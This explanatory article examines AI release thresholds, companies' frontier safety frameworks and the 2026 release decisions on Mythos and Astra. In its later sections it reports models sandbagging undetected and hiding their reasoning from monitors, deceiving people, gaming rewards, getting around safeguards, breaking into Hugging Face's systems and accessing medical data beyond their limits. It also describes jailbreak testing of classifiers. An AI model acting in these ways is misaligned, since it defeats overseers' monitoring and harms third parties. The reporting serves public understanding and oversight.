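# Uniform government thresholds for deciding which AI models are too dangerous to release

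## What a release threshold is and who sets it today

A release threshold is a stated limit beyond which a company may not make an AI model available to outsiders, or may do so only under set conditions. Each AI company currently sets its own threshold, and these thresholds differ. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's models, thinks governments should set one threshold for all companies. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he signed an open letter in October 2026 asking for an international regulator. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also asking for strict limits on the same day in early December 2026.

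### Frontier models and the ways to release them

The dispute is about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, none of which would count now. A rule for frontier models therefore covers a changing set of products unless someone ties it to a fixed number, which then becomes outdated.

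Release means making a model available outside the company that built it. In a general release, any customer can use the model through an app or a paid interface, but the model stays on computers that the company controls. The company sees the requests and can block some of them, close an account or withdraw the model. A limited release works the same way, but only for users whom the company or a government has approved. Publishing open weights gives people the numbers that the model learned in training, which lets them copy the model, run it on their own machines and train it further.

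Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. It can delete its own download page, but not the copies on other people's disks, and it cannot see what those people ask the model to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks spread irreversibly across borders and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. A leak has the same effect as publication. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

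Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, reduce the difference between forms of release to a single multiplier. They write the expected yearly harm that a model adds under release condition *r* as

E[H*ᵣ*] = s*ᵣ* × E[H],

where E[H] is the harm the model would add under general release. The multiplier s is therefore 1 for general release. It falls below 1 for a limited release and can rise above 1 for open weights, since people can then copy the model, strip its protections and build it into autonomous tools. The values that Anterola and colleagues use for s are their own assumptions, and they count the effect of release conditions as the part of their model with the thinnest evidence. The structure is still useful, because it makes plain that "how dangerous is this model?" has no answer until someone specifies who will have it and in what form.

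Developers already use their strongest models internally to write code and carry out AI research, and a rule that applies only at release does not cover this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) found apparently no governance of such use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the main reason for outsiders to care even if every released model is safe, which is that the models a company runs privately shape what it can sell next and how soon. California now requires quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use, and the European Union's code for AI developers calls for a description of how they use a model in development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that neither specifies what the public should learn.

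### Three places to draw a line

A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training it, which makes the threshold easy to apply. But training compute is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

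A capability threshold is defined by something dangerous that a model can do. OpenAI puts a model in its "High" class for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. That wording is reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. "Counterfactual" means that the test is uplift, the amount by which the model raises a person's chance of completing the harmful task compared with not having it. OpenAI measures uplift against the tools that were available in 2021. A company that instead measures against the models already on the market is estimating marginal risk, the extra risk that one more release adds, and that estimate shrinks every time a competitor releases something similar.

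A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of harm of a given severity. Other industries have such limits. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues could offer only a template, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Setting X and Y is partly a scientific problem and partly a question of what a society will tolerate.

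The closer a threshold is to the harm itself, the harder it is to measure. In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies state how much risk they accept, use that figure to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then base their decisions mainly on capabilities, which they can test. They encouraged companies to begin at once, but called regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". At the time, companies had capability thresholds, but almost nobody had a risk threshold to derive them from.

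### What happens when a model reaches the line

The consequences of crossing a threshold depend on the company or law that sets it, and crossing one doesn't always prevent release. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must meet stricter requirements but may still release it. OpenAI is stricter about models in its "High" class, which it will not release until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risk. For its higher "Critical" class, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A threshold could also trigger an outright ban, which would be stricter still.

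Most company thresholds allow release on a condition, which is nearly always that the model has safeguards, meaning the filters, account checks and protections against theft that keep people from using its dangerous abilities. Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models in 2026 is the clearest example of how much safeguards affect who gets access. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, to the restricted group.

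The difference is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor incoming requests. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model on the answers, an older, weaker model responds instead of Fable. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, some of them harmless. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would defeat all the classifiers. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic does not think it can prevent such jailbreaks altogether, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use them at scale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept this arrangement for the next versions in November,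 with a verification programme for organisations that want the less restricted model.

A threshold based only on the bare model would have kept both Fable and Mythos from the public. A threshold that accounts for safeguards requires someone to judge whether they are good enough, and in June Anthropic made that judgement. Such a threshold must also handle open-weight models separately, because classifiers that run on a company's own computers have no effect on a model that someone has downloaded.

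### How companies came to draw the lines

The practice of withholding a language model dates to at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It released a version with 345 million parameters in May, while sharing larger ones with research and security partners, and released the full model in November. OpenAI called this staged release. Published weights cannot be recalled, so the method could allow time for study but could not undo a mistaken release.

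OpenAI set no threshold for releasing GPT-2. At each stage of the release it weighed several factors, including how easily people could generate coherent text with the model, how soon others would replicate it, and what misuse had turned up so far. Before the full version was released, partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI said that so small an increase made it more inclined to publish. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that GPT-2 could be adapted to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". This reasoning was sensible enough for a model that weak, but a company that only compares each model with a slightly smaller one may never find a step that looks too large. OpenAI did ask governments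 to monitor the capabilities of such systems more systematically, so that later decisions would be based on better evidence.

In 2023 companies began to publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out a company's own thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR proposed the idea, and the first framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, appeared that September. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the typical contents of these frameworks "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model can do a certain thing, the company will take a certain measure. Unlike with GPT-2, outsiders could now read the rule before the company had to apply it, though the company still wrote the rule and could change it.

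### The Seoul commitments

Governments first tried to make the practice general at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, committed each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would state the thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". Each company would also explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models came to the thresholds. In the extreme, the companies promised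 "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

That promise is strong, but it leaves companies a lot of discretion. A company could define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. It would take input from its home government "as appropriate". It would go ahead with a model only if it assessed the remaining risk as low enough, so the same company set the threshold, measured the model against it and decided whether the model passed. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty.

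The governments' own commitments were even looser. On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China did not join them, although a Chinese company had signed the companies' commitments the day before. The ministers named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors who seek chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They planned to identify thresholds together with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The UK government announced this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. That description is generous, because the ministers aimed only to have proposals to consider by the French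 summit.

The companies only partly kept their commitments. Four more signed later, making twenty, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) listed eight signatories that had published nothing, including all three Chinese ones, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The published frameworks did not always contain what the companies had promised. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that risk thresholds were often implicit, so readers had to infer them from a company's responses, such as delaying a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but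 it does not state what probability of such harm it would refuse to accept.

The governments did not produce a common threshold at the French summit in February 2025. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called on the participants and the network of government AI safety institutes to provide a timely answer. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still found that companies had set thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification and no shared minimum. They also found that outsiders often could not check the thresholds because the tests behind them were proprietary.

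Legislators have since made part of the Seoul commitments compulsory, but developers still choose their own thresholds. SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". The EU's code of practice calls for measurable risk tiers, which each developer also defines for itself. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the European and Californian rules, like the Seoul commitments, recommend assessing risk but largely leave the method open. Two companies can set quite different thresholds and both comply.

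## Where companies have disagreed about release

The leading companies' written thresholds are more alike than their release decisions in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, describe nearly the same danger from biological weapons. OpenAI has a detailed threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic has none, yet in April Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking skills, while OpenAI released one of similar ability to the public. Both companies considered those skills dangerous, and their disagreement was more about whether safeguards could contain them.

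### What the frameworks say

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The table shows Anthropic's thresholds from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July, and the other four companies' thresholds from the versions that METR compared in December 2025. A "hardened" system is one that its owners have protected well, and an exploit is a working method of attacking a system through a flaw.

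| Company | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with a basic technical background in making and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers novel weapons. | No threshold |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. Critical: help to an expert in developing a highly dangerous new one, or a model that completes the whole process without people. | High: automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or new kinds of attack carried out from start to finish given only a goal. |
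| Google DeepMind | Help to actors with low or medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Several outcomes, from known weapons in the hands of unskilled groups to novel agents made by well-resourced ones | Several outcomes, including an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network |
| xAI | Benchmark scores for malicious use | Benchmark scores for malicious use |

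Anthropic and OpenAI consider almost the same kind of person when they write about biology. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's threshold is slightly harder to reach on paper, because the model must help people use the weapon as well as make it. xAI's framework of August 2025 instead accepted a model for release if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. That test is easy to apply, but it measures only how often the model refuses, not what the model could do for a person who gets past the refusals.

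The companies compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. These baselines stay the same when a competitor releases a model. Meta instead asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the model could become acceptable to release if a competitor released a similar one first.

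Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection against theft for models that cross its lower biology threshold. For models that cross the higher one, it promises to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting biological threats early. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, lists the biology protections among the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do. Meta would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. METR found conditions for halting a release in all five companies' frameworks, but found none for halting development in xAI's.

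At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of staff approves the threat descriptions behind each threshold and advises the company's leaders, who decide. Neither company gives outsiders a veto.

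### What happens if a competitor does not hold back

Anthropic changed its position on competitors in its February rewrite. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research. It therefore keeps a list of measures it plans to take itself and a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. It says of the measures on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

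For models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, an appendix adds promises that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic makes no promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation that prompted the rewrite. In other cases it would "strongly consider pausing", which leaves the choice with its executives. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors already pose the same risk, the board and the trust must approve it.

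In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said that their safeguards might depend on what other developers did. OpenAI's April framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. These clauses are reasonable for each company alone, since holding back does little good if the same capability is available elsewhere, but together they mean that one careless release could lead several companies to loosen their requirements at once.

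*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raised the same worry in December 2025, in the most detailed scoring of these documents so far. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored twelve frameworks on how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and on how it governs its decisions. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from not doing things that at least one competitor already does.

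The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. But SaferAI scored what companies had written rather than what they did, and it gave more credit for having a commitment than for its quality. It also scored Anthropic before the February rewrite. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which company would withhold a given model, as became clear in the following months.

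### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage its own systems. The company had never required such a review before. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day flaws (those unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available.

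Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026) that its decision to withhold it from general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy's measures, Anthropic judged catastrophic risk to be low, and it thought the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would stay low, "with substantial uncertainty", even after a general release. So the year's best-known refusal to release a model came from executives' judgement about a danger that their framework had no threshold for.

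Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers have similar tools. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Contracts restricted the participating organisations to cybersecurity work. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and checking and repairing flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck.

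Bengio objected to Anthropic deciding who got access to its Mythos model. "What about all the companies and all the countries that didn't get access?" he asked in an interview with Nolan (2026) for *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*. The first companies to get the model were American, and the Bank of England had to press Anthropic for access on behalf of British banks. Bengio wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to make such decisions. His objection would stand even if Anthropic had chosen well, because a limited release lets some organizations repair their systems before others.

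Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar cyber skills, but OpenAI did so within weeks. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in April with what it called its strongest safeguards to date. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking exercises with a hidden target. Mythos did slightly better on one other major test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that both models could complete substantially longer cyber tasks than its earlier trend predicted. These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that a large difference in skill is unlikely to explain the two companies' decisions.

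However, OpenAI strictly limited cyber requests in the public version of the model. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, it checks who customers are and then loosens the classifiers for approved defensive work. In May it added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source told Axios that it was roughly on a par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). The same week, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model that it treated as High for both cybersecurity and biology (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026), by then an ordinary rating for a product on general release.

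On 2 June, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said a general release of such cyber skills would need much stronger safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. By then, OpenAI's model had been on sale for more than a month. Anthropic's public release of Fable 5 a week later was consistent with its position, because it had blocked that model's cyber skills. It had not yet solved the harder problem of letting defenders use such skills while stopping attackers.

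### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out a rating of Critical, its highest cyber threshold, for Astra, a model still in development. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, its first at that level, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser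 and ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

Anthropic described Mythos Preview in similar terms in April. Both models could find unknown flaws in major browsers and operating systems and write exploits for them without help. But OpenAI's definition of Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened systems. Whether Mythos Preview would have met it depends on how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as hardened. Two evaluators could disagree about whether the same model meets the definition, which would be a problem for any regulator who copied the wording into law.

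OpenAI could release Astra despite its Critical rating once it had sufficiently reduced the risk, and the company concluded that it had. It had delayed parts of the work for several weeks to strengthen protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightly limited cyber requests in the general release. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and wider access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

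In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs classifiers on its traffic and investigates suspicious accounts. Because a model this skilled could cause harm even without a malicious user, the company added monitoring that can stop a task if the model appears to be doing something unauthorised. In tests that tempted models to attack the systems around them instead of doing their assigned task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did.

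Monitoring of that kind relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) conceded that this had become less reliable. Astra had more control over its reasoning than Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform deliberately, it could do so undetected. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, called this "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". OpenAI denied that Astra's thinking was hidden and said that it had not intended the model to write out less of its reasoning. Its overview also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. The framework gives no rule for weighing better behavior against greater difficulty of monitoring, so OpenAI's leaders had to decide that themselves.

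### Anthropic's biology thresholds

The two companies have behaved much more alike on biology. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached its lower threshold, which covers weapons that already exist. That threshold called for safeguards, but Anthropic still released the model, just as OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Instant despite its High rating in biology.

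In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the conclusion but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Anthropic had changed the wording of that threshold in May. In 2025 its higher threshold concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A model now meets the threshold if it could stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing weapons that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A team with millions of dollars would have to be able to use the model to complete work for which it would otherwise have had to recruit such a specialist. Anthropic (2026) said the revision was meant to track the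 threat of concern more closely. The new wording describes the danger more clearly, but within the same year the company defined the threshold, redefined it and then judged that its newest model fell below it.

### Doubts inside the companies

By November, some of the sharpest disagreement was inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than any on sale and that researchers had found difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

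According to these people, models get better at gaming their training rewards as they grow more capable, including by getting around safety measures. They said the most advanced models had also shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing a false version for the people checking it. The second claim goes further than what OpenAI had published about Astra. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit first.

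The article cannot show how common these views are, because its sources are anonymous and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. It is still good evidence that a few executives decide "Anthropic's view" and "OpenAI's view" of what is safe to release, and that some of their colleagues disagree.

One option under discussion was to keep the strongest models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

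Six days after the article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted either decision. He did not need a threshold to justify them, because Anthropic's framework lets the company pause whenever it sees fit and resume when it decides that the filters are good enough.

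### Safeguards, customers and timing

The companies may instead have agreed about the danger and differed in how ready they were to manage it, which would also explain much of this history. OpenAI had first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February and had strengthened its safeguards with each launch since, so it already had experience filtering cyber requests from the public when it released GPT-5.5. Anthropic launched its filtered version of a Mythos-class model in June. From then on, both companies offered a restricted model to everyone and a less restricted one to people they had vetted. On this reading, the April disagreement reflected a difference of about two months in when the companies were ready.

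Their choice of customers supports the same conclusion. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations joining Glasswing in June could affect more than 100 million people, so it made sense to help them first. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools eventually, and planned to widen access through a verification programme, much as OpenAI was already doing. Later events are harder to interpret because the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June and GPT-5.6 began as a limited release.

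Timing does not fully explain these disagreements. When Anthropic wrote in June that no developer it knew of had adequate safeguards for a general release of these cyber skills, it in effect disagreed with a decision OpenAI had already made. In September OpenAI decided that its protections were sufficient for a model at its highest cyber rating, and in November Anthropic decided that its own were not good enough for its next models. Those models may well be stronger than Astra, so the two decisions are not directly comparable. But each company had to judge how often its filters would fail and how much harm it could accept when they did. Neither has published a figure for how much harm it would accept.

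The companies' disagreement is therefore narrower than the headlines of 2026 suggested, but a shared capability threshold would not settle it. If a government had adopted OpenAI's definition of Critical, Astra would have crossed it, and someone would still have had to decide whether a model that refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests, with further filters behind it, was fit for public release. A rule that made Anthropic and OpenAI act alike would have to specify how well safeguards must work as well as what a model can do. The industry has not yet agreed on how to measure the effectiveness of safeguards, though OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

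## The case for thresholds set by government

Bengio supports a government threshold because he objects to companies deciding which models are too dangerous to release, whether or not Anthropic or OpenAI decided badly in 2026. In April, soon after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, he told Nolan that it made no sense for private individuals to be "deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". He wanted "an agency really in charge of overseeing these kinds of decisions", and over the following months he described what it should do.

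### What Bengio proposes

Bengio made his fullest statement on 23 September in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, which called for an agreement that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. They would need liability insurance and, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, a licence. They would also have to report every security incident. Because the duty to show safety begins at training, it would also cover models that a company builds only for internal use.

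The speech contains no figure for how much harm counts as large-scale or how certain the experts must be. In an October essay for the news site Transformer, *Bengio* (2026), Bengio described his speech to the council as very similar to those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. He summed up the message partly as "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". This makes more sense as a rule that a developer must convince the experts before going ahead. Read literally, it would be a risk threshold of zero, which no developer could prove it had met.

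Supporters of government thresholds argue that AI companies can harm people who never chose to use their products. Each company judges its own model with money at stake, and companies that delay a release lose ground to competitors. The company with the loosest standard therefore determines the risk everyone else is exposed to, and supporters say only governments can hold all the companies to the same standard. Some parts of this argument are much stronger than others.

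### Harm to outsiders and conflicts of interest

Outsiders bear much of the harm from a dangerous AI model. In a June interview with Bloomberg (*AI Scientist Bengio*, 2026), Bengio described a model that one country builds and somebody in a second country uses to attack a third. The victims have no contract with the developer and no say in its decision to release the model. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the sale. Courts can sometimes correct an externality by making the seller pay damages, but this works badly for catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

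Outsiders can also lose when a company withholds a useful model. The organisations with access to Mythos Preview could use it to find flaws in their software, while everyone else had to wait for access or for repairs. Anthropic did not have to compensate them for the delay either. The harm to outsiders is a good reason for somebody to represent them, but it does not show that a regulator would withhold more models than the companies do.

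Specialists also worry about this conflict of interest. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), an expert survey from the University of Oxford, concluded that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them. It warned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Companies' accounts are audited by outsiders for the same reason. However, a survey of opinion cannot show how often AI companies underestimate risks in this way.

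The survey gives less support to a single threshold. It concluded that different types of threshold should use different measures, such as a model's capabilities, its training compute, the probability and severity of harm, or the setting in which people use it, and that some thresholds should not concern the model at all. A government that followed this advice would adopt several thresholds, which would be uniform in the sense that the same set applied to every company.

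A threshold also needs someone willing to refuse a release. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, June 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, argued that this had become urgent because new models were starting to approach the established thresholds, most of which companies had set themselves. A company that has just paid to train a model is badly placed to refuse its release, since it would lose income while its competitors would not.

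Companies do sometimes refuse to release a model, however. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In OpenAI's alignment tests, the model deceived people more readily than earlier models and more often overstepped its limits to finish a task. OpenAI cancelled the release just before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

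The journalist Jasper Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He noted that the company had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. The cancellation is good evidence against the crudest version of Bengio's argument, that companies always put profit first. But the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of why this model failed, and OpenAI could have reached the opposite decision without asking anybody.

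### Competition between two companies

Bengio told Bloomberg in June that incentives were pushing companies to go "faster and faster" and to neglect safety. An example with invented numbers shows when a common rule would help. Companies A and B have each finished a model that can break into well-protected systems. Each can release its model now or hold it for six months while improving its filters. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units, with A's profit first.

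| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A releases** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If company B holds its model back, company A earns 8 by releasing and 6 by holding. If B releases, A earns 4 by releasing and 1 by holding. Releasing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each release also does 5 units of harm to outsiders. Society then has a net gain of 12 units if both companies hold and a net loss of 2 units if both release.

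Now a government fines any company that releases the model before its filters are good enough. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If it is more than 3, each company does better by holding, whatever the other does. If it is between 2 and 3, a company will hold only if it expects the other to hold as well. A regulator who catches half of all violations therefore needs a fine above 6 to bring the expected fine above 3.

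This rule would help both companies, which may explain why they keep asking for it. In another Bloomberg clip, *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety principles*, Bengio said they were asking for an agreement among governments that would put every company on "a level playing field". The companies would oppose the rule if the numbers were slightly different. For example, if each earned 7 when both released, they would prefer the race to a shared delay. A rule would still be worthwhile, because the 10 units of harm to outsiders outweigh the 2 units of extra profit, but the companies would be unlikely to propose it.

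In other cases a law changes little or nothing. If customers avoided reckless companies, a company that released alone might earn 5 instead of 8. Each company would then hold as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and a believable promise could replace the fine. If the company that held alone also earned 5 instead of 1, both would hold without any promise. A law would also have no effect if its threshold were so loose that both models passed.

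The rule can also fail when the government can fine company A but not company B. A then withholds its model and earns 1, while B releases its model and earns 8. Attackers can use B's model, and if that one model gives them everything they need, the law shifts profits from A to B without making anyone safer.

Real companies are probably somewhere between these cases. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic later paused its general releases, all without a law requiring it. The penalty for caution is therefore smaller than in the first table, at least for companies that are already ahead. Jackson worried more about Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which were behind and had more to gain from a competitor's delay.

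### Why the least cautious company decides

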